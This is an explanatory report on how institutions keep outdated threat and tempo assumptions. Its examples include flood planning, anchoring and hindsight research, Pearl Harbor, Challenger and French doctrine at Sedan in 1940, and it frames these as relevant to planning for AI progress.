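# How institutions hold on to outdated assumptions about threats, and what this means for the pace of AI

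## What does it mean for an institution to be anchored on an outdated threat model?

Armies, health ministries, river authorities and technology companies all plan around a threat model, which is an organisation's working account of who or what could harm it, by what means, and under what conditions. Part of this account is usually in a written plan. The rest is implicit in budgets, equipment and training courses, and nobody may ever have stated it as a claim. A threat model that was once accurate can keep shaping what an organisation buys and rehearses long after it has stopped being true. Military planning and public health have long had this problem. It now arises for artificial intelligence, where developers and governments have to plan around a disputed rate of progress.

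Suppose a town's engineers designed a flood barrier in the 1960s using fifty years of rainfall records. Their threat model was a river overflowing its banks after days of winter rain, and they based the barrier's height and the number of staff on call on that model. Since then, the rain has grown heavier and builders have paved the fields upstream, so water runs off them faster. The barrier's height and the number of staff on call have not changed.

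The engineers also assumed that the river would take a day and a half to rise. This is a tempo assumption, the part of a threat model that covers how quickly events will unfold and how much time there will be to respond. Armed forces hold many of their tempo assumptions in doctrine, the taught and written rules for how they expect to fight. An army that allows itself two weeks to mobilise has assumed that an enemy will give it two weeks, whether or not that assumption is written in any manual.

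An institution is anchored on an outdated threat model when it keeps an old default assumption in its plans, budgets and routines, or adjusts it too little, after good evidence against it has arrived. A town that had no way of knowing that the climate had shifted would be mistaken but not anchored, because it lacked that evidence. An organisation that revises its plan every year can still be anchored if it makes only a tenth of the change that the evidence justified.

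An organisation can be wrong about what the threat is or about how fast it comes. Suppose a town relies on a riverside barrier to stop floods. If the next flood rises through the storm drains, the town has misjudged the kind of threat, and the barrier will not help however early the warning comes. If the water comes over the bank where the engineers expected, but in half the time, the town has misjudged only the speed. The first error calls for different equipment, while the second may only require getting the existing equipment ready sooner. An error about speed is probably easier to miss, because staff who rehearse the plan are still practising the correct actions. An organisation can also make both errors at once, when a new means of doing harm is also a faster one.

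### Warning time and response time

Warning time is the time between the first usable sign of a threat and its arrival. Response time is the time an organisation needs to notice, decide and act. The basic condition for preparedness is that the first be at least as long as the second:

warning time ≥ time to notice + time to decide + time to act

Suppose a gauge upstream registers a rise 36 hours before the water reaches the town. Staff need 6 hours to notice and confirm the reading. The mayor, who must approve closing the road that runs through the barrier, needs 8 hours to decide, and the crew needs 10 hours to set the gates. Response time is 24 hours, which leaves 12 to spare. Then the paving upstream cuts the warning time to 18 hours. The town is now 6 hours short, though its barrier, crew and plan haven't changed. If the crew learns to work twice as fast, the response still takes 19 hours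 and the town floods. If the council instead lets the duty engineer close the road on her own authority, and she decides in 1 hour instead of the mayor's 8, response time falls to 17 hours and the gates shut an hour before the water arrives.

A gauge reading that looks like fifty earlier false alarms technically starts the warning period, but it gives the town no usable warning because the town can't tell it from another false alarm. The town could get more warning by acting on weather forecasts instead of the gauge, but it would then close the road on many days when no flood came.

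Institutions also have a longer time scale, the review interval, which is the time between one scheduled revision of a plan, policy or law and the next. Suppose a town has 40 hours' warning of a flood and needs 20 hours to respond, and the council reviews its flood plan every five years. If warning time shrinks by an hour a year, it will be 35 hours at the next review, which still leaves a comfortable margin. If it halves every two years, the margin will be gone by the end of the second year, and warning time will be about 7 hours by the review in year five. For the three years before that review, the town would be unable to respond in time, even though its plan was not yet due for revision.

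Meeting the condition does not guarantee safety, because a barrier that closes on time may still be too low. But even a good barrier is useless if it closes late.

### From one person's estimate to an organisation's plan

The word "anchoring" comes from experimental psychology. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment in which people estimated percentages, such as the share of United Nations members that were African countries. The experimenter first spun a wheel of fortune marked from 0 to 100. Participants judged whether the true figure was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then moved up or down from that number to their own estimate. The median estimate was 25 per cent in the group that saw 10 and 45 per cent in the group that saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Decades later, in a passage of *Thinking, Fast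 and Slow* reproduced in *The Irrationality of Price Anchoring* (2011), Kahneman explained that he and Tversky had rigged the wheel to stop only at 10 or 65.

Other results in the same paper come closer to what planners do, because they show people anchoring on their own estimates. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from one to eight. The median answer was 512 among students who saw the sequence written upwards from 1, and 2,250 among those who saw it written downwards from 8. The correct answer is 40,320. Both groups had apparently multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted the result upwards by far too little. The paper also drew on studies in which people stated a range that they were 98 per cent sure contained some unknown quantity. In most of these studies, the true value fell outside the range about 30 per cent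 of the time. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this partly to anchoring, since people start from their best guess and do not move far enough from it in either direction. A planner who chooses a worst case by adjusting from the expected case will choose one that is too close to it.

Later research supports anchoring in general more strongly than it supports the wheel result. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, found a large average effect of 0.825 standard deviations, and the effect remained large after a correction for journals' preference for positive results. The meta-analysis also found evidence that random numbers have weaker effects as anchors, or none. A preregistered experiment with 1,968 participants, *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, likewise found that anchors had weaker effects when they carried less information about the answer.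 Random anchors do sometimes work. In *Influencing Pain Inferences Using Random Numerical Anchoring*, a wheel programmed to land on 8 or 2 shifted people's ratings of a hypothetical patient's pain.

The anchors that matter for organisations are informative ones. Last decade's flood level, for example, is a sensible starting point, much better than a number from a spun wheel. This makes organisations more likely to anchor on it and makes it harder to call doing so an error, so the definition above requires good contrary evidence.

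None of this establishes anything about organisations, because their plans come out of meetings, votes, procurement rules and chains of command, which can enlarge or cancel the biases of the people involved. *Bias in Judgment* (Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer, 1996) reviewed the experiments that compared individuals with groups and found no general pattern. In its theoretical model, whether groups are more or less biased than individuals depends on several things, above all on how the group reaches its judgement.

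The way a committee decides can make it more or less likely than its individual members to keep an outdated assumption, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose each member of a five-person committee has a 60 per cent chance of keeping the old flood figure, independently of the others. If the majority decides, the committee keeps it 68 per cent of the time. If instead one member with the right figure can always persuade the rest, the committee keeps the old figure only when all five members are wrong, which happens about 8 per cent of the time. Majority voting helps if each member's chance of error is 40 per cent, because the committee's chance of error is then 32 per cent.

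The direction of the error can also differ between a group and its members. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, tested whether revisions to professional forecasts predicted later errors. A forecaster who raises a forecast and then turns out to have raised it too far has overreacted to the news. Individual forecasters typically overreacted, while the consensus forecast, the average across all of them, moved too little. This can happen when each forecaster sees different news and overreacts to it, while the average includes many people who have not seen it. It would therefore be wrong to infer from the consensus forecast's slow response that individual forecasters typically underreact.

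"Institutional anchoring" here means a pattern in what organisations do. The word "anchoring" comes from psychology, but using it here does not imply that the same psychological mechanism is at work. The term brings together findings from several literatures, including the psychology of judgement, organisation theory, military history and the study of intelligence failures. An organisation could show the pattern even if nobody in it were anchored, for instance if every engineer in the town knew the rainfall figures were out of date but the maintenance contract still ran for eleven years.

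### A test for anchoring

After a disaster, people can nearly always find an old assumption to blame. This report therefore describes an institution as anchored on an outdated threat model only when four conditions all hold.

1. A default assumption is on record. A plan, budget, manual or official statement from before the event shows what the organisation expected.
2. Contrary evidence was available before the event, either inside the organisation or from people it could reasonably have asked.
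3. Plans did not change enough. Where the assumption concerned tempo, the warning-time condition supplies a measure: did the changes bring response time back within warning time?
4. Rival explanations, chiefly cost, politics and bad luck, do not account for the failure.

The fourth condition does the most to distinguish anchoring from other causes of failure. Suppose the town's engineers reported the new rainfall figures, and the council priced a higher barrier but chose to build a hospital instead. The council knowingly took a risk, perhaps a reasonable one. If a landowner blocked the works in court, the explanation is political. The barrier could also fail through bad luck. A barrier built to withstand the worst flood in a hundred years has a 1 per cent chance of being too low in any given year, and so about a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in thirty years, even if every figure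 behind it is correct. One flood therefore proves very little about the engineers.

In practice these explanations overlap. A council may reject a higher barrier as too expensive because it is weighing the price against the old estimate of flood damage, in which case both cost and anchoring explain the decision. We can separate them by finding out which damage estimate the council used.

### Hindsight and the choice of cases

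The second condition, that contrary evidence was available, is the most exposed to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as having been more predictable after learning that it happened. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003, reprinted from 1975), Fischhoff gave students a passage of about 150 words on the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only the passage. Four other groups read an added last sentence that gave each group a different outcome as the true one, so three of the four were misinformed. All the students then estimated how likely each of the four possible outcomes had been, given the facts in the passage. Students who had not been told the result gave a British victory a probability of 33.8 per cent on average, against 57.2 per cent among those told that the British had won. Across this and other events, naming an outcome raised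 its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

The outcome students were told also changed how relevant they found the evidence. On a seven-point scale, the detail that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" scored 5.78 among those told of a British victory and 4.11 among those told of a Gurkha one. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have done had they not known the outcome, and the inflation shrank only slightly, to 9.2 points. When he asked others to guess the answers of students who really had not known, it was 8.7. Historians face this last task when they ask what a general staff should have seen coming. Fischhoff recalled in *Hindsight bias* that Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 study of the attack on Pearl Harbor had strongly influenced his research. Wohlstetter examined how people came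 to blame the Navy's commander for missing signals that had been buried in noise.

Attempts to repeat the 1975 study have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records one success, by Chen and colleagues with 890 participants, and two failures. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's own retrospective, reports that researchers have found the bias beyond those vignettes, in a wide range of experimental and real-world settings. It also reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, while helping them reconstruct past perspectives might have some. A historian who merely resolves to be fair is therefore unlikely to gain much. Using documents dated before the event should help more, if the historian reads the reassuring ones as well as the alarming ones, such as whatever else reached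 a minister in the same month as a warning memo.

An institution may be surprised because of bad luck rather than an outdated threat model. Fischhoff also argued that occasional surprises are inevitable when information is limited, and that it is unfair to condemn the people caught out without also admitting that the system they worked in was fallible.

The choice of cases can also mislead researchers. Disasters leave inquiries and archives behind, so researchers study them. Imagine a hundred towns, of which eighty still use old rainfall figures and twenty have updated theirs. Over a decade, one in ten towns in each group floods, which makes eight from the first group and two from the second. An investigator who visits only the flooded towns will find that 80 per cent of them had outdated figures, and may well conclude that outdated figures cause floods. The investigator would have to visit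 some of the ninety dry towns to discover that the figures made no difference in this example.

Some of those dry towns would also have spent heavily on a barrier against rain that never came. Such errors seldom lead to a public inquiry, but they cost money and make the next warning harder to believe. An organisation can meet the first three conditions of the test and never suffer a disaster. Without some count of such organisations, nobody can say how much an outdated assumption adds to the risk.

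## Why do organisations keep an assumption after the evidence has changed?

Much of what a large organisation does each day repeats what it did the day before. Many explanations of institutional anchoring start with that repetition, because a procedure based on an old assumption can stay in use for years without anyone having to defend the assumption. Others start with how people interpret evidence or what happens in meetings. More than one explanation may apply to the same failure.

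### Routines and practised skills

The organisation theorists Richard Cyert and James March argued in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) that managers follow standard procedures rather than compare every possible course of action. Managers look for an alternative only when results fall below a target, and even then they look first for something close to the existing procedure. They also set the target largely by what the firm has recently achieved, so it drops after a run of poor years. An outdated assumption can survive as long as results meet the target, because managers have no reason to look for it.

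*Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988) reviewed this and later research and pointed out that routines preserve the lessons of past events but not the history behind them. For example, a new duty officer in a flood-prone town learns that the river takes 36 hours to rise. If nobody tells her that the figure dates from before builders paved the fields upstream, she can't know that it is out of date.

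The political scientist Graham Allison extended the argument to governments in his study of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. He argued that leaders can choose only among actions for which their organisations already have the equipment and training. In one of his examples, the Russian army in 1914 could mobilise fully or not at all, so the tsar could not order a partial mobilisation. If governments work this way, the best forecast is that a government will do tomorrow what it is doing today, at least until a disaster forces a change. Allison presented these ideas as tendencies that hold more or less, and that caution is warranted. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, examined the internal logic of his models and concluded that they needed substantial reformulation.

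Organisations sometimes test an alternative, but the test can mislead them. Suppose the town's crew can set its old flood gates in 10 hours, after years of practice. A new kind of gate would take a practised crew 4 hours, but this crew has never used it and needs 14. The council runs a trial, sees 14 hours against 10, and keeps the old gates. The crew keeps practising with those and gets down to 9 hours, so the next trial makes the new gates look even worse. Levitt and March called this a competency trap. Good results with an inferior procedure lead an organisation to keep practising it, so the organisation never gains enough experience with a better procedure to make that one worth using.

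The trap is less likely when the new method is far better. If an untrained crew could set the new gates in 8 hours, the council would switch after one trial. The trap is also less likely when people learn the new method quickly. It is more likely when an organisation is quick to pick a favourite among competing methods, because it may drop the better one after a single poor result.

Experience barely tests assumptions about rare threats. Levitt and March observed that in very good times only an exceptionally bad routine leads to failure, so organisations credit their success to whatever routine they were following. Most towns will go thirty years without a hundred-year flood. Over that time a useless flood plan has the same record as an excellent one, and the staff who maintain the useless plan can reasonably feel competent. Even a failure may not change minds, because a policy's supporters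 tend to conclude that people did not pursue it vigorously enough.

### Reading new evidence in the light of old beliefs

In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, Jervis (1968) examined how states misjudge one another's intentions. He proposed that decision-makers fit new information into the theories they already hold, especially when the information is ambiguous and they are confident in the theory. Part of his evidence was an experiment by Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman, who showed people some playing cards with the colours reversed, such as red spades and black diamonds. People took longer to recognise these cards than ordinary ones, and at first sometimes mistook them for ordinary cards. After correctly identifying one reversed card, they recognised others much more quickly.

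Jervis thought that fitting evidence to theory could be rational. No theory accounts for every observation, and scientists who gave up a well-supported one whenever they found an anomaly would make no progress. But holding on to a theory occasionally means missing a discovery. In 1795 the astronomer Lalande noticed that a star had apparently shifted its position. He crossed out his first observation and put a question mark beside the second, and so missed the chance to discover Neptune.

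People who turn out to be right may treat evidence the same way as people who turn out to be wrong. In Jervis's reading, Winston Churchill and Neville Chamberlain each fitted Nazi actions into his own hypothesis about Hitler. A correct warning therefore doesn't show that its author was more open-minded than the people who ignored it. Jervis still expected decision-makers to err more often by clinging to established views than by abandoning them too easily, but he offered this as a hypothesis, not a measured frequency.

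An organisation's interests can also affect how its members read evidence. Jervis gave the example of the CIA, which would have lost its special place in the American government if espionage had stopped mattering to national security. He was not surprised that the agency interpreted information in a way that stressed the continued need for espionage. Yarhi-Milo later theorised that organisational interests and practices, along with individual biases, influence which signs of an adversary's intentions people find credible. The theory predicts that political leaders and intelligence agencies in the same country will watch for different signs.

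Sometimes the way an organisation divides up its work keeps the evidence from reaching anyone who could interpret it. Henderson and Clark's *Architectural Innovation* (1990) distinguishes a product's components from its architecture, the way those components work together. Once an industry settles on a standard design, firms set up a department for each component, and engineers learn which facts about the other components they can safely ignore. This saves a lot of effort while the architecture stays the same. But if a rival combines the same components in a new way, the important change is in the connections between departments, which few people are watching.

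Henderson and Clark give the example of Kasper Instruments, which by 1973 supplied about half the market for contact aligners. These machines hold a patterned mask against a silicon wafer and shine light through the mask to print a circuit. Contact can damage the mask or contaminate the wafer, so engineers developed the proximity aligner, which leaves a small gap between the two. The mechanism that sets the gap has little effect on a contact aligner's performance, but it is critical in a proximity aligner, where it must hold the mask parallel to the wafer at exactly the right distance.

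Kasper slightly modified its existing mechanism and sold the result as a proximity aligner. When customers complained that it was inaccurate, the firm blamed many of the problems on wafer-processing errors, which it believed had been the main source of trouble with its contact machines. A Kasper team then judged Canon's rival proximity aligner by the criteria for contact aligners, overlooked its redesigned gap mechanism, and declared it a copy of Kasper's own machine. Canon made 67 per cent of all proximity aligner sales up to 1986, and Kasper made 8 per cent. Kasper left the industry in 1981.

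Kasper had other troubles, including repeated changes of top management and difficulty running a high-volume factory, so its blind spot does not account for the whole failure. The wider pattern is more persuasive, because the leading firm failed to keep its lead in each of the industry's four such changes in architecture. However, Henderson and Clark chose this industry partly because it offered several examples, and they interviewed engineers who already knew which products had won.

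A military planner can make Kasper's mistake when an enemy combines familiar weapons in a new way, as Germany did with tanks, aircraft and radios against France in 1940.

### Signals and noise at Pearl Harbor

Japan's attack on the American fleet at Pearl Harbor in December 1941 surprised a government that could read Japanese codes. Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962) explained the surprise by distinguishing signals, the information that pointed to the attack, from noise, the much larger mass of irrelevant or misleading information around them. According to History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter*, other intelligence had pointed to Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines as the target, and earlier false alarms had made America less alert. American planners also had trouble believing that Japan would start a war it could not hope to win, and this doubt helped to determine which reports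 they took for noise.

A lack of signals can itself be evidence, and analysts can misread it. In *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018) built a mathematical model of an analyst who revises the probability of an attack as each signal arrives, then weighs the consequences of a false alert against those of a missed one, allowing for the time a response would take. When they applied the model to the days before Pearl Harbor, they found that the Japanese fleet's radio silence had carried considerable information, which analysts misinterpreted at the time. The probabilities of the various possible attacks remained fairly low, but the potential damage was severe enough to make the analysis valuable to commanders. Since they built the model with hindsight, their result is better evidence of what an analyst could have worked out than of what one would have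 noticed at the time.

Better intelligence alone would not have been enough. Commanders in the Philippines had about nine hours' warning after the attack on Pearl Harbor, and Japanese aircraft still caught many American bombers on the ground. The defenders had enough time, but no practised response to a sudden air attack. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote of people's inability "to rise to the occasion until they are sure it is the occasion" in his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, excerpted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018).

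### Three warnings

Jervis also proposed that people can keep a belief more easily when contradictory information arrives bit by bit than when it arrives all at once, because each piece is small enough to overlook, dismiss or treat as an exception. A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much evidence an organisation can lose this way.

Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that an old assumption is wrong. Three warnings then arrive, and each was three times as likely to occur if the assumption is wrong as it was if the assumption is right. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is easiest to apply to odds. A 5 per cent probability is the same as odds of 1 to 19, and each warning multiplies the odds by three:

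odds after n warnings = (1/19) × 3ⁿ

After one warning the odds are 3 to 19, a probability of about 14 per cent. After two they are 9 to 19, or 32 per cent, and after three they are 27 to 19, or 59 per cent.

Now suppose that a different official handles each warning. Each one starts with a 5 per cent chance that the assumption is wrong, correctly raises it to 14 per cent, concludes that the assumption is probably still sound, and closes the file. Nobody passes on the new estimate, so the next official starts again at 5 per cent. The organisation's estimate never passes 14 per cent, even though it has received enough evidence to think the assumption more likely wrong than right.

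Multiplying by three for each warning is correct only if the warnings are independent both when the assumption is right and when it is wrong. In either case, one warning must not make another more likely. Three reports that repeat the same informant's story count as one warning, so the probability stays at 14 per cent however many officials pass the story on. Real warnings often overlap in part, which puts the probability after three warnings somewhere between 14 and 59 per cent.

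The 59 per cent figure also holds only if the three warnings are all the evidence there is, as when an organisation commissions three tests and all three give bad results. If warnings could arrive at any time, months without one are evidence too. Suppose a warning comes in 30 per cent of months if the assumption is wrong and in 10 per cent if it is right. Each quiet month then multiplies the odds that the assumption is wrong by 70/90, or about 0.78. After a year with three warnings and nine quiet months, the probability that it is wrong is about 13 per cent, slightly less than after a single warning considered alone. An organisation that records warnings but not quiet months will therefore overestimate the chance that its assumption is wrong.

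### Agreement and the acceptance of small failures

Bringing the warnings together in one meeting helps only if the people there are willing to voice their doubts. The psychologist Irving Janis argued in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972) that close-knit groups of advisers are often unwilling to do so. One of his cases was the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. In his account, the danger is greatest when a cohesive group is under stress, has little contact with outside experts and has a leader who makes his preference known. Members then keep their doubts to themselves, pressure anyone who dissents and take silence for agreement, so the group considers few alternatives and makes no plan for failure.

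Experiments have given this theory only weak support. In a 1977 test by Matie Flowers, teams whose leader encouraged discussion proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts than teams whose leader pushed his own view, as Janis would have expected. But cohesion, which is central to the theory, made no significant difference. Ramon Aldag and Sally Fuller reviewed the research in 1993 and found little convincing support for the full theory. Much of the evidence came from case studies of decisions that had already turned out badly. When an official inquiry reports groupthink, as the United Kingdom's Covid-19 inquiry did, it may have shown that the experts agreed and were wrong without showing that Janis's mechanism was the reason.

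An organisation can also discuss a problem openly and gradually get used to it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described this in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in a booster rocket, past the rubber O-rings that should have sealed it. Engineers had found damaged O-rings after several earlier flights, starting in 1981, although the design allowed for no damage. They worked out the cause, calculated that the seal still had a margin of safety, and recorded the risk as acceptable. Similar damage on a later flight then fell within their experience. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. On the night before the launch, engineers at the company that built the boosters advised against flying in such cold weather, but managers found their data inconclusive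 and overruled them.

In Vaughan's account, the engineers mostly followed NASA's own rules and documented what they found. Each safe return seemed to confirm their analysis, so evidence that should have added to their doubts made them more confident. A safe return is some evidence of safety, so their reasoning was hard to fault at the time. NASA accepted many other shuttle faults through similar procedures, and most did no harm. Challenger shows how this process can end in disaster, but we can't judge from one accident how often that happens.

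### What changes a military doctrine?

Despite these obstacles, armed forces sometimes change how they plan to fight, even in peacetime, when they have no battles to learn from. Kuo (2021), in *The Promise and Surprising Peril of Military Innovation*, grouped the main explanations by the factors they emphasise, including relations between civilians and the military, politics within a service, and culture.

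Barry Posen argued in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984) that the decisive pressure to change military doctrine usually comes from civilians. Officers tend to prefer a stable doctrine because change disrupts careers and training and creates uncertainty. When politicians begin to fear a war, they look into military plans and demand changes, often with help from a dissident officer who has the expertise they lack. Posen's examples included British air defence in the late 1930s, when ministers pressed an air force that favoured bombers to spend more on fighters.

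Stephen Rosen doubted that outsiders could achieve this. In *Winning the Next War* (1991) he argued that officers who ally themselves with politicians lose the trust of their colleagues. In his view, peacetime innovation begins when respected senior officers develop a new idea of how to win and then create a promotion path that lets junior officers who specialise in the new methods rise to high command. The US Navy's aviators gained such a path between the world wars. In the British case, Rosen gave more credit than Posen did to air force officers who had worked on air defence since the First World War.

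Elizabeth Kier argued in *Imagining War* (1997) that the same civilian decision can have different effects depending on a military's culture. In 1928, French politicians cut the term of conscription to one year. French officers believed that men with so little training could fight only defensively, so they wrote a defensive doctrine. Officers with other beliefs about conscripts might have responded differently.

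This dispute affects how fast we should expect an organisation to revise an assumption. On Posen's account, a doctrine could change within a few years if politicians become alarmed early enough. On Rosen's, change takes about as long as a junior officer needs to reach senior command, which is usually decades, and an emergency can't shorten that by much. Kier's account gives no general timetable, because the response depends on the service. It is also plausible that ministers start a change and reformers inside the service have to carry it through. The three books draw on few cases, and Posen and Rosen read the same British episode in opposite ways, so those cases are unlikely to settle the question.

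### The case for keeping the old assumption

An organisation that rewrote its procedures after every alarming report would create new dangers, because hundreds of people can act together in an emergency only if each knows what the others will do. The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued in 1984 that societies favour organisations that perform reliably and can account for their actions. To do that, they argued, an organisation must keep the same structure from day to day, which is partly why it is hard to change.

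Changing a routine also costs money and temporarily reduces skill. If the flood crew trains on new gates, it spends less time practising with the old ones and may be good at neither for a season. *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* describes how, in general, exploring new alternatives slows improvement in existing skills. Recognising the need for change does not remove the difficulty. Henderson and Clark described how GCA, a later leader in the aligner market, fell behind Nikon even after it had fully recognised the threat. GCA had organised its engineers by component, and they struggled to understand an advantage that came from how Nikon's components worked together.

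False alarms give organisations another reason to be cautious about changing an assumption. In the calculation above, a single warning leaves an 86 per cent chance that the old assumption is sound. An organisation that overhauled its plans after every such warning would do so needlessly about six times in seven. Jervis argued more generally that too little rigidity can be as harmful as too much. How strong a doubt must be before an organisation acts on it depends on how harmful it would be to change plans needlessly and how harmful to keep a false assumption.

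Armed forces have also harmed themselves by changing. Kuo argued that this is most likely when a service's commitments grow while its resources shrink. The service then gambles on a new capability and dismantles older ones to pay for it, before it has good evidence that the new one works. Between the world wars, Britain and Germany both developed new forms of armoured warfare. The German army used its tanks together with other arms, while the British army formed armoured brigades almost entirely of tanks and expected them to fight with virtually no support. Those brigades performed poorly in the North African desert in 1941 and 1942. The British army was right that tanks would matter, but it went too far in abandoning the older practice of combining them with infantry and artillery.

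Kuo also found that nearly all theories of military innovation rest on cases in which the change improved performance. Rosen had looked for harmful innovations in the American armed forces, found no clear-cut examples, and left mistaken innovations out of his study. Such research cannot show how often an armed force would have done better to keep its old doctrine.

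## What did interwar armies assume about the speed of the next war?

Between the world wars, French commanders expected a war with Germany to last several years, with battles that moved at the pace of their artillery. An influential group of British tank officers expected battles so fast that infantry and artillery would hardly take part. The French expectation contributed to the defeat at Sedan in May 1940, and the British one to a run of defeats in North Africa in 1941 and 1942.

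### Methodical battle

The French army called its doctrine *bataille conduite*, usually translated as methodical battle. *A Policy of Defeat* (Campbell and McIntyre, 2018) describes how units moved on a strict timetable between phase lines, which were lines on the map that a unit had to reach before it received the order to continue. Corps and higher commanders controlled the heavy artillery to concentrate its fire. They planned to weaken an attacker with that fire and then destroy him in a massive counter-attack. Orders travelled by field telephone and courier, as they had in the First World War. Between 1923 and 1939, the army spent only 0.15 per cent of its budget on communications equipment.

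A unit in such a system can't easily take advantage of good luck. Suppose a battalion reaches its phase line an hour early and finds the next ridge undefended. Friendly artillery is due to shell that ridge in half an hour, so the battalion can't advance. The commander has to ask for a new schedule through regiment, division and corps, over a telephone line that the enemy may have cut. By the time he gets an answer, the enemy may have occupied the ridge.

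That delay matters less if the enemy is equally slow. The French army assumed that a future war would resemble the later stages of the last one, according to History of War's review of *The Seeds of Disaster*, Robert Doughty's history of the doctrine. Campbell and McIntyre add that French officers had studied only a few battles of that war, all French victories from 1918.

The doctrine also suited the soldiers France had. The First World War had killed over 4 per cent of the population. Conscription fell from three years to eighteen months in 1923, according to Ng's *The Twenty Years Armistice and the "Mechanical Force"*, before the 1928 cut to one year that Kier described. The term went back up to two years in 1935, but the yearly intake was about half its normal size because so few children had been born during the war. Commanders wanted to avoid casualties they could not replace, and they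 had to rely on reservists who had trained briefly and long ago. A reserve officer can follow a timetable more easily than improvise an attack. The historian Kiesling argued in *Arming Against Hitler* that the French recognised the German threat and were not paralysed by it.

French officers noticed that vehicles were getting faster. The commission that wrote the army's 1936 manual accepted that new equipment would speed up battle somewhat, but saw no need to change how commanders controlled it. By then, officers had little freedom to disagree in public. In 1935 General Maurice Gamelin, who would command the Allied armies in 1940, had ruled that serving officers needed the high command's approval for every article, lecture and book.

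### A plan for a long war

The Allies expected the war to last for years. Shuster (2023), in *Trying Not to Lose It*, describes a French strategy of staying on the defensive for at least two years while France and its allies built up their forces before attacking. British planners expected the war to follow a similar course and last about three years. Neither country's planners worked out in detail how the offensive would defeat Germany.

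Gamelin worried most about having enough divisions. He believed that France could not hold off Germany alone, and that an advance into Belgium would keep Britain in the war, add 22 Belgian divisions to his line and keep the fighting away from France's industrial north. His Escaut plan of September 1939 sent French and British troops a short way into Belgium and held much of the French Seventh Army in reserve near Reims. In November he replaced it with the Dyle plan, which moved the line another 65 to 95 kilometres east and committed the whole Seventh Army to its northern end. The Breda variant of March 1940 sent that army a further 48 kilometres, into the Netherlands, to link up with ten Dutch divisions. The plan succeeded in numerical terms, because in May 1940 the Allies had 151 divisions to Germany's 135.

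All these plans depended on the main German attack coming through central Belgium. General Alphonse Georges, Gamelin's subordinate, objected that the attack might strike the centre of the French line instead, and that the Breda variant took away the reserves he would need there. Gamelin answered that abandoning the Netherlands was out of the question.

His expectation was reasonable. The Maginot Line, the chain of forts along the German border, existed partly to make Germany attack through Belgium. Early German plans, in the autumn of 1939, did put the main effort there, and when a German aircraft made a forced landing in January 1940, Belgian soldiers captured papers describing such an attack. But Hitler thought the plan too predictable. He took up General Erich von Manstein's proposal to send most of the armoured divisions through the Ardennes, a region of wooded hills in Luxembourg and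 southern Belgium, and across the river Meuse near Sedan. By the spring, this change had made the French expectation wrong.

### Sedan, 10–15 May 1940

German troops entered the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg at dawn on 10 May. The best French and British units drove into Belgium and met little resistance on the way to the Dyle. Some 240 kilometres south of the Seventh Army's destination, three armoured divisions under General Heinz Guderian set out through the Ardennes towards Sedan. France had put some of its weakest reserve divisions there because commanders thought the hills and the river would provide much of the defence.

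On 11 May Guderian's divisions pushed back the French cavalry sent to delay them. Gamelin began moving reserve divisions towards the Meuse, but the trains ran mostly at night to avoid air attack, and nobody treated the move as urgent. On the evening of 12 May the Germans reached the river and entered the part of Sedan on the near bank. French engineers blew up the bridges.

French commanders now expected the enemy to pause. General Aimé Doumenc, a senior staff officer, later explained that they had assumed the enemy would follow French procedures. A French army would have brought up plenty of artillery before trying to cross a defended river. The commanders thought this would take the enemy five or six days, enough time for the French to reinforce their side of the river.

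The Germans used aircraft in place of most of that artillery. They bombed the French positions for much of 13 May, and at about four in the afternoon, less than a day after the Germans had reached the river, infantry and engineers began crossing in rubber boats. By nightfall they held high ground on the other side, and many French gunners had fled after hearing false reports that German tanks were already across. The engineers finished a bridge during the night, and the tanks then crossed.

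The French reserves closest to Sedan received orders on the evening of 13 May to counter-attack, but did not start until the next morning, when German tanks were already there to meet them. British and French bombers attacked the bridge on 14 May, lost many aircraft and failed to destroy it. A French armoured division arrived south of the town that day, but the corps commander spread its tanks along a defensive line instead of attacking. Guderian turned two of his divisions west, towards the Channel. On the morning of 15 May the French prime minister, Paul Reynaud, telephoned Winston Churchill to say the battle was lost. German tanks reached the coast five days later, cutting off the Allied armies in Belgium.

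The French had counted on at least five days between the enemy's arrival at the river and the assault, but they got less than one. The divisions on their way to Sedan might have arrived in time with five days' warning, but they had no chance with less than one. The French responded barely any faster despite the shorter warning, and their commanders needed a whole night to organise a local counter-attack.

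### How much did the mistake about speed matter?

The familiar account of 1940 is that the French prepared to refight the last war while the Germans invented a new kind. American Heritage's *Excess Caution* discusses *The Battle of France, 1940* by the French historian Adolphe Goutard, who thought that French soldiers had learned only some outdated tactics from the First World War. American writers often use the defeat as a warning. In *Methodical Battle Didn't Work Then Won't Work Now*, Roncolato (1996) told fellow US officers that they were repeating the French mistake by basing their tactics on the unusual conditions of the 1991 Gulf War.

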